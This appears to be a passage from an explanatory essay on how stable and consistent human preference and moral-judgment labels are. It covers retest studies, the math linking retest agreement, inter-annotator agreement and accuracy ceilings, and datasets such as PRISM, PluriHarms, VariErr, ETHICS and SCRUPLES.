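Choosing who should get a donated kidney is closer to ordinary preference labeling, because people compare two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed people pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, 60 pairs per session. In the larger of their two studies, six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details reshuffled. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

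Three of the six pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second only 5, and the first had waited longer and had two elderly dependents. Participants chose the first patient 99 percent of the time, and individuals made their usual choice 99 percent of the time. The other three pairs were closer. In one, the first patient would gain slightly more years and had more dependents, but had waited less time and would be able to work less. The group split 63 to 37, and individuals made their usual choice 86 percent of the time.

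That 86 percent makes people look more consistent than they are. A person's "usual" choice is whichever one they made more often, so even someone who tossed a coin would score at least 50 percent. If a person makes their usual choice 86 percent of the time, two of their answers picked at random match with a probability of 0.86² + 0.14², or 0.76. People varied from complete consistency to an even split, and allowing for this raises the average to about 0.80. So on the close pairs, about one repeat in five would give a different label.

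On all three close pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not explain the inconsistency. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The amount of information does not explain it either, because the easy pair described above and all the close pairs differed on five features.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was a close one for them. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to years gained, waiting time and other factors, and used those weights to score each patient. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the less stable the person's answer was (on the close pairs, gap and stability had a rank correlation of 0.54). This test is slightly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs. *Moral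 Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, estimated the weights only from other pairs and still found the link.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this kind of wavering as a weak preference, so some unstable labels still carry information. But the developer needs repeated answers to tell that a preference is weak, because a single answer looks the same whether the preference is weak or strong.

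People in the follow-up departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and most often where the trade-offs were hardest. To check for gradual change, Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12), so there was a little drift within two weeks.

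The people with the most consistent answers relied more and more on the few features they cared about most. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early labels the better guide, or working out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

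Models that each learned from one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the researchers scored the models against unstable answers, and even a perfect model of someone's underlying view would miss some of those. But the least steady group's error rate also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would have raised the error rate by the same amount throughout, so some of these people seem to have changed how they decided.

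### Chatbot answers after three days

Retests of chatbot preferences are rarer and much smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

People preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so in some of the other 24 pairs they may have moved to a tie instead of reversing their choice. In the main study 18 percent of judgments were ties, and someone answering at random with that tie rate would pick the same side again about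 41 percent of the time, well below the 68 percent observed.

The difference between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points, but the samples are so small that the 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to +37 points. It would be wider still if it accounted for all the comparisons coming from just ten people. The retest therefore can't establish that strong preferences are more stable, though the kidney studies make it likely. The overall figure of 68 percent could also easily be ten points too high or too low.

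The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences and kept the 291 clear ones out of 673. This may well have been the right decision, but they discarded more than half of the usable preferences because of a difference measured on 29 repeated judgments. Their reward model's reported accuracy of 72.8 percent therefore applies only to pairs on which people had a clear preference.

Ordinary preference data could be less stable than this. The researchers used a language model to pick pairs of answers that differed substantially, and people judged answers to their own questions, which they presumably understood better than crowdworkers understand questions written by strangers.

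### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every label records a preference, and they rely on older research about unstable answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on many policy issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with the answers they gave later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, and later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

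The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decision-making, including work by the psychologist Paul Slovic. People may choose A over B but rate B higher when they score each separately. They also respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate, even though the two mean the same thing. These answers may be sincere but still depend on what comes to mind.

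Ghafouri and colleagues derive a procedure for sorting labels from this research. If someone's answer changes when the same question is repeated, they suspect a non-attitude. If it changes with the wording, they suspect a constructed preference. Illogical answers suggest confusion about the task, and answers that pass every check count as genuine preferences. The first rule is too hasty, because answers can also change when the choice is difficult. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers on close calls, often after thinking for longer, but were almost perfectly consistent on easy ones. They evidently had views about who should get a kidney, but those views did not settle every case.

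The researchers applied their procedure to PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They looked for nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 pairs, about a fifth of those they compared. The two answers were the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same chatbot. The scores in those 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average.

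They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and a reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. They attributed the remaining case to a real but unsettled view.

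Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so, as they acknowledge, the 57 percent figure can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. In a separate check, they count about 55 percent of a much larger set of PRISM pairs as inconsistent, but they seem to match pairs by prompt alone. If so, the set includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

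The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. They then classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes, a result the criterion nearly guaranteed. A person might have liked the greeting less when a better one appeared beside it. Still, a reward model probably couldn't learn anything useful from scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly sentence.

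### Reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using the harm ratings in PluriHarms, where a hundred people rated the same 150 requests. No request appeared twice, so the researchers searched for requests with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent. There were 281 cases in which someone rated both requests in one of these pairs. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent.

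| Pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The requests are similar but not identical, and the 15-point gap between their average ratings suggests that many people saw a difference. One mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The other mentions maximizing power output, which could be a reckless operator's aim. In the software pair, one request specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, and the other asks for detailed steps. An annotator who rates the requests in a pair differently may have read them closely enough to notice such differences.

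The larger problem is the lack of exact repeats for comparison. If the same person would rate an unchanged request 30 points differently a day later, rewording doesn't explain a gap of that size. The figures show that individual harm ratings in the middle of the scale are inconsistent, but not how much of the inconsistency comes from wording.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The remaining annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and more inconsistent annotators tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.65). The researchers conclude that unstable labels make the verdicts more permissive.

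The details suggest a smaller effect. In their simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.7 percent appears to add the two comparisons, for a total of 28 requests. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would flip only 17, or about 11 percent. The dataset also deliberately favors borderline requests, which flip easily.

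A more basic problem is what "inconsistent" means here. Without repeats, the researchers could not measure retest agreement. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

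A value near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. But a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, which a careful annotator should rate differently. Under this measure, these differences count as inconsistency, while someone who rates every request about self-harm 100 appears perfectly consistent.

This may also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter, since people who rate near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Dividing the variance within a theme by the person's overall variance corrects for this if they use a narrow range for all their ratings, because both variances shrink together. It doesn't correct for a narrow range on only some themes. For example, two annotators could both have an overall variance of 900. On five severe requests from one theme, the strict one gives 96, 98, 100, 100 and 100, a variance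 of about 3, and the lenient one gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, a variance of 250. Their inconsistency scores are about 0.004 and 0.28, even if both would give exactly the same ratings again next week.

Selecting annotators by this measure may therefore favor strict ones, who would change some borderline verdicts to "harmful". The result shows that the choice of annotators affects safety labels, but it is not evidence that people who give unstable answers are more permissive.

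### Objections and a cheap remedy

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many labels cancels random errors but not errors tied to wording or layout, because those push many annotators in the same direction. This is correct in principle, and the reactor requests may be an example, if the 15-point gap comes from the wording.

Carelessness probably explains a minority of the large gaps between an annotator's ratings, though it could easily explain a single 100-point swing. The researchers say that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators distinguished clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones. The Goldman Sachs ratings give this some support. Careless clicking should affect every pair, but only 5 percent of people rated the two harmless Goldman Sachs requests more than 30 points apart, compared with over 20 percent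 for the other two pairs.

Critics can also point out that chatbots trained on such labels work well. Ghafouri and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The bad labels may do little harm in typical use, or models may learn the robust patterns despite them. Human evaluations of the finished chatbots may also have the same faults as the training labels, and so fail to reveal the damage. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. They argue only that some labels may not be preferences. This is a weaker assumption than that all labels are preferences, and developers can test it.

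The test need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5 percent of the items adds 500 labels and $250. If the labels were choices between two answers, 500 repeats would be enough to measure overall retest agreement to within about four percentage points, versus about ten for the 75 repeated comparisons of chatbot answers. Repeats alone would not distinguish people with no view from people whose view depends on the wording, so for important datasets Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording another 10 to 15 percent of the items.

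## How to tell noise from lasting differences between people

Researchers can compare how steady each person's answers are on a retest with how often different annotators agree. The comparison shows how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone answered again, which neither figure can show alone. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should report both.

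### From two agreement rates to one variance

Suppose annotators compare a short answer with a long one. Let p_h be the chance that person h picks the short answer on any one occasion. The population share, p, is the average of p_h over everyone a developer might ask.

If two different people judge the pair, each picks the short answer with probability p. They both pick it with probability p², and both pick the long one with probability (1 − p)². Agreement between annotators is therefore:

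A = p² + (1 − p)²

If one person judges the pair twice, the two answers match with probability p_h² + (1 − p_h)², which multiplies out to 1 − 2p_h + 2p_h². Retest agreement, R, is the average of this over people. The average of p_h is p, and the average of p_h² is p² + Var(p_h), where Var(p_h) is the variance, a measure of how widely people's chances spread around p. Substituting both gives:

R = 1 − 2p + 2p² + 2 Var(p_h) = A + 2 Var(p_h)

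R is the chance that a person makes the same choice when asked twice, and A is the chance that two different people make the same choice. Half the gap between R and A is the variance between people in their probability of picking a given answer, which measures their lasting differences. If the short answer is picked 70 percent of the time overall, A is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. If every person picks it with probability 0.7, the variance is zero and R is also 0.58, so people agree with their own earlier choice no more often than with a stranger's. If 70 percent of people always pick the short answer and 30 percent never do, the variance is 0.21 and R is 1.

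The gap between retest agreement (R) and agreement between two people (A) can't exceed 1 − A, so (R − A)/(1 − A) is the fraction of the disagreement that lasts. In the kidney study, the group split 63 to 37 on one close pair of patients, which makes A about 0.53. Retest agreement on the close pairs was about 0.80, so a little over half of the disagreement was lasting. The true fraction may be lower, because people saw the same pairs many times and may have remembered their answers.

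*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves the same relation between R and A, and also shows that a developer without repeats can't tell why labels disagree. If the labels on a pair split evenly, everyone may be wavering, half the people may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference and the form may have forced them to choose. When every label comes from a different, unidentified person, all three situations produce the same data, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many labels the developer buys. The developer might want to handle each situation differently, by averaging out the wavering, adapting the chatbot to each of the two camps, or asking a better question of the people with no preference.

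Asking raters the same question again reveals two camps that consistently disagree, but it doesn't separate raters who waver from those who have no preference, because both can give inconsistent answers. The form needs an option such as "no preference" to tell them apart. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) similarly separates a rater's errors from the stable set of options the rater would accept. A rater who consistently thinks both answers are fine may still choose differently on a retest that allows only one choice.

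### What can distort the gap

The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once p_h is fixed. Memory violates this assumption and can raise R. Suppose everyone picks the short answer with probability 0.7, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. R is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.79. R would also be 0.79 if nobody remembered their first answer, but half the people held fixed views (with 70% of them favoring the short answer) and the rest picked the short answer with probability 0.7 each time. Changes of mind lower R.

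Even an undistorted gap measures only the amount of lasting difference between people, not how it is distributed. R is also 0.79 if 70 percent of people pick the short answer about 91 percent of the time and the other 30 percent pick it about 20 percent of the time. Nobody's view is completely fixed in that case, but each person leans toward one answer. Distinguishing this case from a mixture of fixed and wavering people takes at least three answers per person.

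R and A must also come from the same items and the same population. The 68 percent retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has no matching figure for agreement between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. In other datasets, the retested annotators may be the most conscientious ones, who would be more consistent than the rest.

Small samples introduce a further error. A developer might estimate p from five labels on an item and put it into the formula for A. When the true share is 0.7, this gives 0.66 on average instead of 0.58, because squaring the observed share in effect also compares each label with itself. The estimated variance is then 0.04 too low on average, which is a large error because the variance can be at most 0.21. Counting matches between different annotators avoids the problem.

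Measuring lasting differences between people on a single item can take many repeated answers. Saravanan and colleagues derive a guarantee under which sorting one item correctly with 95 percent confidence could take more than 15,000 people answering twice, if the item lies 0.1 from the dividing line on their scale from 0 to 1. That is the worst case, and their simulations needed far fewer repeats when the items differed clearly. The formula also holds for averages over items, so a few hundred repeats spread across a dataset can show how much of its disagreement is lasting, but not on which items.

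In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), annotators disagreed with each other about as often as one annotator disagreed with their own earlier labels. The annotators sorted images into five classes, partly by how much cloud hid the view. Two annotators gave an image the same label 47 percent of the time. One annotator relabeled 232 images after three months and repeated the earlier label 46 percent of the time. When the researchers merged the classes into good and poor visibility, this annotator repeated 89 percent of the labels, and other annotators typically matched them 91 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because only one person was retested, and on different images from those used to compare annotators. But it suggests that most of the disagreement came from a blurry boundary between classes rather than from some people being stricter about clouds.

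A large gap doesn't prove that people hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that steady differences in how people interpret the task also add to the variance.

### How accurate a model can be

The population share also determines the ceiling, the best score that any model could reach against labels on which people differ. Suppose a model must predict the label of a new annotator about whom it has no information. If it predicts the short answer, it will be right with probability p, and if it predicts the long one, with probability 1 − p. The best possible accuracy on the item is therefore the larger of the two:

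ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

If each annotator independently picks the short answer with probability p = 0.7, a model can match an annotator's label at most 70 percent of the time, which it does by always predicting the short answer. Two annotators agree only 58 percent of the time because each picks the long answer 30 percent of the time, and that choice has only a 30 percent chance of matching the next person's. The short answer has a 70 percent chance.

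Its advantage remains when the target is a majority vote, as these figures for p = 0.7 show.

| Label to match | One annotator | Model that always picks the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| One new annotator's label | 58% | 70% |
| Majority of three new annotators | 61% | 78% |
| Majority of a very large group | 70% | 100% |

A model can therefore match the majority label better than a typical annotator does without understanding the question better. It has learned from many people's labels, so individual quirks largely cancel out. The majority label is also less noisy than one person's label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this second effect with three human coders per text. Language models generally agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, and using the majority label raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average.

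Researchers have often treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to challenge this practice in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates how inaccurate this limit can be for essay grades. In one simulation, two raters scored 1,000 essays from 0 to 10, each with a typical random error of two points. The weighted kappa between the raters was only 0.68, but a model that knew every essay's true score would have reached 0.89 against their average score.

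Uto's formula predicts this closely. If 68 percent of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between essays, averaging two raters halves the error variance and raises the figure to 81 percent. The ceiling is the square root of 0.81, or 0.90. The calculation assumes that every essay has one true score and that all departures from it are random, so it would count lasting disagreement about what makes an essay good as error.

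For choices between two answers, the average agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Suppose two annotators agree 73 percent of the time across a dataset. Everyone may agree on 46 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54 percent. The best model would then get all of the first group right and half of the second, for a total of 73 percent. Or annotators may split in the same proportion on every pair. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 then gives a share of about 0.84 for the more popular answer, so the ceiling is about 84 percent. Other mixtures give ceilings between these two.

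A third label per pair doesn't narrow the range, because the rate at which three people all agree follows mathematically from the rate at which two do. A fourth label helps, because four annotators would split two against two on about 20 percent of the pairs in the first dataset and about 11 percent in the second. Without this information, a developer whose reward model scores 73 percent can't tell whether the model has reached the limit or is still eleven points below it.

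Scores on items where annotators are closely divided also distinguish poorly between good and bad models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when the certainty of the labels approaches 60 percent, expected accuracy is about 60 percent for both people and models, and a score above 80 percent on 100 or more items is almost impossible. In its experiments, models that were weak on clearly labeled items outperformed humans on uncertain ones. A model that outscores annotators on contested questions may therefore only be predicting the popular answer.

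Knowing who is judging can raise the highest accuracy a model can reach, but only if the differences between people last. At p = 0.7, a model that knows each person's view could predict every label if those views are fixed, but it would be right only 70 percent of the time if everyone wavers in the same way. R is therefore a better guide than A to whether personalization could work.

A model can also report the share instead of picking a side. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that predicting the true share on a divided pair scores better than any single verdict under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the prediction and the label, which is coded as 1 or 0. When the share is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.30 for a confident prediction of 1 and 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7. A better estimate of the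 share can't remove the remaining penalty.

### Whether a task has one right answer

The gap between R and A combines two kinds of lasting difference. One annotator may be stricter about everything, while another may be strict about drugs but relaxed about privacy. Chew and colleagues separate these with a model in which four components determine how likely someone is to give a particular label:

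tendency = item + annotator + occasion + (annotator × item)

The item component is ambiguity, the annotator component is a person's habits across all items, the interaction component is a person's steady reading of a particular item, and the occasion component is noise. The components add up on the log-odds scale, so the same amount of strictness changes the probability of a label most when an item is close to evenly divided. Researchers can separate the interaction from noise only if the same people judge the same items more than once.

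The 500 pairs of sentences that Chew and colleagues analyzed come from VariErr, a dataset described in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators could give each pair more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each label they chose. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

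In one item, annotators had to decide whether preprints can cost as much as $5 if, according to the text, newspapers might charge only five or six cents for each one. One annotator called the two statements contradictory because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two others accepted it. Two annotators had given the more careful answer that the text gives no upper limit, and all four annotators later accepted that answer.

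Annotators stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Removing the ones they rejected raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes explained a meaningful part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. But annotators may have changed their minds after reading the other explanations, so this was not an independent retest. The researchers had also drawn the items from a set on which earlier annotators disagreed, and the figures would probably be better for ordinary items.

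Chew and colleagues tested whether the task behaves as if each item has one right label by modeling the chance that one annotator, acting as judge, accepts another's label. If each item has one right label, most of the variation in acceptance should come from the items, because people reject labels mainly where the question is hard. If the right label depends on the person, more of the variation should come from the labelers and from particular pairs of labeler and judge who share a view.

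| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 |
| Item | 0.97 |
| Pair of labeler and judge | 0.48 |
| Labeler | 0.13 |

The table only partly supports Chew and colleagues' conclusion that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single one. By their criterion, variation between labelers and between pairs should greatly exceed variation between items, but it is much smaller. The largest source of variation is how readily each judge accepts labels in general. In the model, average acceptance is about 90 percent, so a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76 percent of typical labels, and one equally lenient would accept 97 percent. These differences may last even if judges agree on which label best fits each item.

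The variation between pairs is closer to what the test is meant to detect. But in four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own labels, which they may be more inclined to accept. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and describe their test as "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation.

A second analysis also supports their conclusion. Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous items, but the odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower on those items. They seem to have found their own readings of ambiguous sentences coherent even when others disagreed. This finding is tentative because it depends on the same partly circular measure of ambiguity.

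### Recognizing manipulation twice

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on a task closer to moral judgment. The 25 annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. There were five each of psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, and one member of each group judged each dialogue. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and finally the first 30 again from scratch.

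Annotators could mark several techniques, so the researchers calculated alpha from the overlap between the sets that different annotators marked. If one person marks flattery and guilt and another marks only flattery, they share one of two techniques, which counts as half a disagreement.

| Group | Alpha between annotators, first round | Alpha between annotators, second round | Alpha within annotators |
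|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |

Annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another, which suggests that some of their differences last. But they also disagreed with themselves a great deal, so a minority label doesn't necessarily reflect a distinct point of view. These alphas can't be used directly in the formula for R and A, because they are corrected for chance and count partial matches. If the chance correction were the same within and between annotators, about 18 percent of the disagreement between people would be lasting. The true figure is probably higher, because the correction within annotators also removes each person's general preference for certain techniques.

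Learning could raise it further. Annotators reported feeling more competent by the end, and some of their changes look like refinements. For example, they kept only 41 percent of their "liking" labels and often changed the others to the more specific "labeling". Language models also predicted the majority labels on the other dialogues slightly better when the researchers gave them examples from the second round. With 30 examples, the average overlap with those labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536.

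This gain is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The researchers clarified the task in a session after the first round, so the second-round labels and the test labels may match better simply because both came after that session. If annotators had mostly been learning to see the same techniques, they should also have come to agree more with each other, but their agreement rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

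The experts were more consistent than the others, both with themselves and with one another. But the gap between self-agreement and agreement between people was about the same in both groups, roughly 0.11 to 0.12. Expertise seems to have reduced the noise in the labels without removing the lasting differences between labelers.

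## What datasets of everyday moral judgments show

Nearly everyone has a view about lying to a friend or keeping extra change from a shop clerk, so everyday moral judgments are a promising place to look for preferences that most people share. The amount of agreement in a dataset of these judgments depends heavily on how its creators chose the acts and handled the disputed ones. Some creators removed items on which annotators disagreed, while others kept every vote.

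### Clear cases by design

ETHICS, the dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, covers five kinds of judgment. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, and other crowdworkers relabeled them. The dataset includes only items on which enough workers agreed, and the threshold for agreement depended on the kind of judgment.

| Kind of judgment | What annotators decide | Examples | Rule for keeping an item |
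|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 27,000 | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Duty | Whether an excuse, or a supposed duty of someone's role, is reasonable | 25,000 | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits a scene | 38,000 | All 3 agree |
| Well-being | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 23,000 | A majority of 7 accepts the ranking |
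| Common sense, short scenarios | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 10,000 | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Common sense, long stories from Reddit | The same | 11,000 | At least 95% of 100 or more votes agree |

Most of this material was easy to judge even before filtering. In one duty item, someone asked to walk a dog can reasonably excuse themselves by saying it had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not by saying the neighbors don't walk their dog. For the short commonsense scenarios, each writer had to describe one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual stories from the Reddit set.

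The answer options also raise agreement. An annotator who thinks an act is fine and one who thinks it is debatable will both choose "not clearly wrong", so their labels match even though their views differ.

### What a consensus filter guarantees

When a dataset keeps only the items on which at least four of five relabelers agree, high agreement among those relabelers on the remaining items is no evidence of a shared morality. If they had labeled by tossing coins, 37.5 percent of the items would still pass, and every one of those would show agreement of 80 percent or more. The filter also lets through many disputed items. For example, an item that divides the population 70 to 30 has a 56 percent chance of passing.

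Evidence of a shared core has to come from labels that were not used in the filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such labels by asking English-speaking crowdworkers in India to relabel the short commonsense items in the test set, with ten people per item. The majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings rather than different values.

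That figure describes majorities, and individuals could have agreed with the labels much less often. If each annotator in India had independently had a 74 percent chance of matching each label, the majority of ten would have matched about 94 percent of them. So the relabeling is good evidence that the two groups lean the same way on these items, but it doesn't show how many people in either group dissent.

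Testing whether a model can predict the labels is a second independent check that they aren't random, because no model could predict random labels better than chance. In 2020, RoBERTa-large, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, was trained on one part of the dataset and then matched 90.4 percent of the commonsense labels in another. It matched 63.4 percent on a harder test, partly because the researchers had built that test from items that two small models tended to get wrong.

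The best average over the five kinds of judgment was 71.0 percent on the ordinary test and 47.9 percent on the hard one. For justice, duty and virtue, a model earned credit only if it got every item in a group of related ones right, so random guessing scored just 6 to 8 percent on those tasks. These results show that even early models could partly learn a pattern in the labels, but they are not an upper limit for later models.

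Some of the early errors clearly came from the models rather than the labels. RoBERTa-large rated winning $100,000 as slightly more pleasant than winning $101,000, though annotators would hardly disagree about which is better. It also rated a half-full cup as better than a half-empty one.

The filtered set therefore shows that people share a core of moral judgments and that a model can learn to predict them, but it doesn't show how large that core is. Even the fraction of examples that survived filtering would be little help in estimating its size, because the writers were asked for clear cases.

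Hendrycks and colleagues also kept about 1,000 contentious Reddit stories, on which the leading verdict had between 40 and 60 percent of the vote. They tested whether models trained on clear-cut stories could identify the contentious ones by their uncertainty, and found that the models did this poorly. In random pairs of one contentious and one clear-cut story, RoBERTa-large was more uncertain about the contentious story 69 percent of the time. The figures for two other models were 58 and 56 percent, where guessing would give 50.

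### Keeping every vote

For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, and about 627,000 verdicts from other users. A commenter can blame the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one story, the poster told an insurance salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend had called this rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesman.

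Scruples includes the full set of votes for each story, so it contains the disagreement that ETHICS leaves out. There is probably more disagreement in Scruples than in daily life, since people tend to post when someone has already objected to what they did. Some of the disagreement is also false, because software extracted the verdicts from the comments and made occasional mistakes.

Scruples also has a simpler part, with 10,000 random pairs of short actions taken from the story titles. Five crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Disputed pairs stayed in the dataset, but the labels were still mildly filtered for consensus, because crowdworkers first had to pass a screening that rated their reliability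 by how well they agreed with others.

### Estimating the best possible score

The previous section's formula for the ceiling needs the population share for each item, but most stories have too few votes to reveal it (the median is eight). Lourie and colleagues therefore devised an estimator called BEST, short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. It works in four steps:

1. Assume that each story i has hidden population shares, p_i, one for each possible verdict, and that the N_i recorded votes, Y_i, are random draws from them. This is a multinomial distribution, which extends coin-tossing to more than two outcomes: Y_i ~ Multinomial(p_i, N_i).
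2. Use all the stories together to estimate how such shares are usually spread. Lourie and colleagues describe the spread with a Dirichlet distribution, p_i ~ Dirichlet(α), and choose the α that makes the recorded votes most likely. Small values of α mean that most stories have a lopsided vote, and large values mean that most stories split in similar proportions.
3. Combine the general pattern with the votes on each story. The result is Dirichlet(α + Y_i), so α acts like a few imaginary votes added to the real ones.
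4. Draw possible shares from this distribution, treat them as the prediction of an oracle that knows the population but not the individual votes, and score the prediction against the votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

If annotators vote four to one on a pair of actions and each side gets one imaginary vote, the distribution in the third step is Dirichlet(5, 2). The share for the majority's choice averages 71 percent, less than the 80 percent observed, because five votes are weak evidence. The drawn share is below one half about 11 percent of the time. In those cases the oracle would choose the other action and miss the majority label, so its expected accuracy on this pair is 89 percent. It would be 98 percent after a unanimous vote and 66 percent after a vote of three to two.

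In simulations, the estimated accuracy of the oracle was within about 1 percent of the true value, even with only three votes per item or with shares that did not follow a Dirichlet distribution. The simulations did not test the assumption that people vote independently. That assumption is doubtful on Reddit, where users can read earlier comments before voting. If those comments influence voters, a story's final split depends partly on who commented first. No model could predict that from the story, so BEST would be too high.

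### Simple pairs and full stories

Lourie and colleagues compared models with this estimate using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They averaged it across verdicts, giving rare verdicts the same weight as common ones.

| | Pairs of actions | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.783 | 0.305 |
| Human annotators | 0.804 | 0.490 |
| BEST estimate | 0.846 | 0.707 |

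The best model of the time scored almost as well as people on the pairs and not far below the estimated maximum, but it scored far below both on full stories. It was again a version of RoBERTa, so the gap is better evidence about models in 2020 than about current ones.

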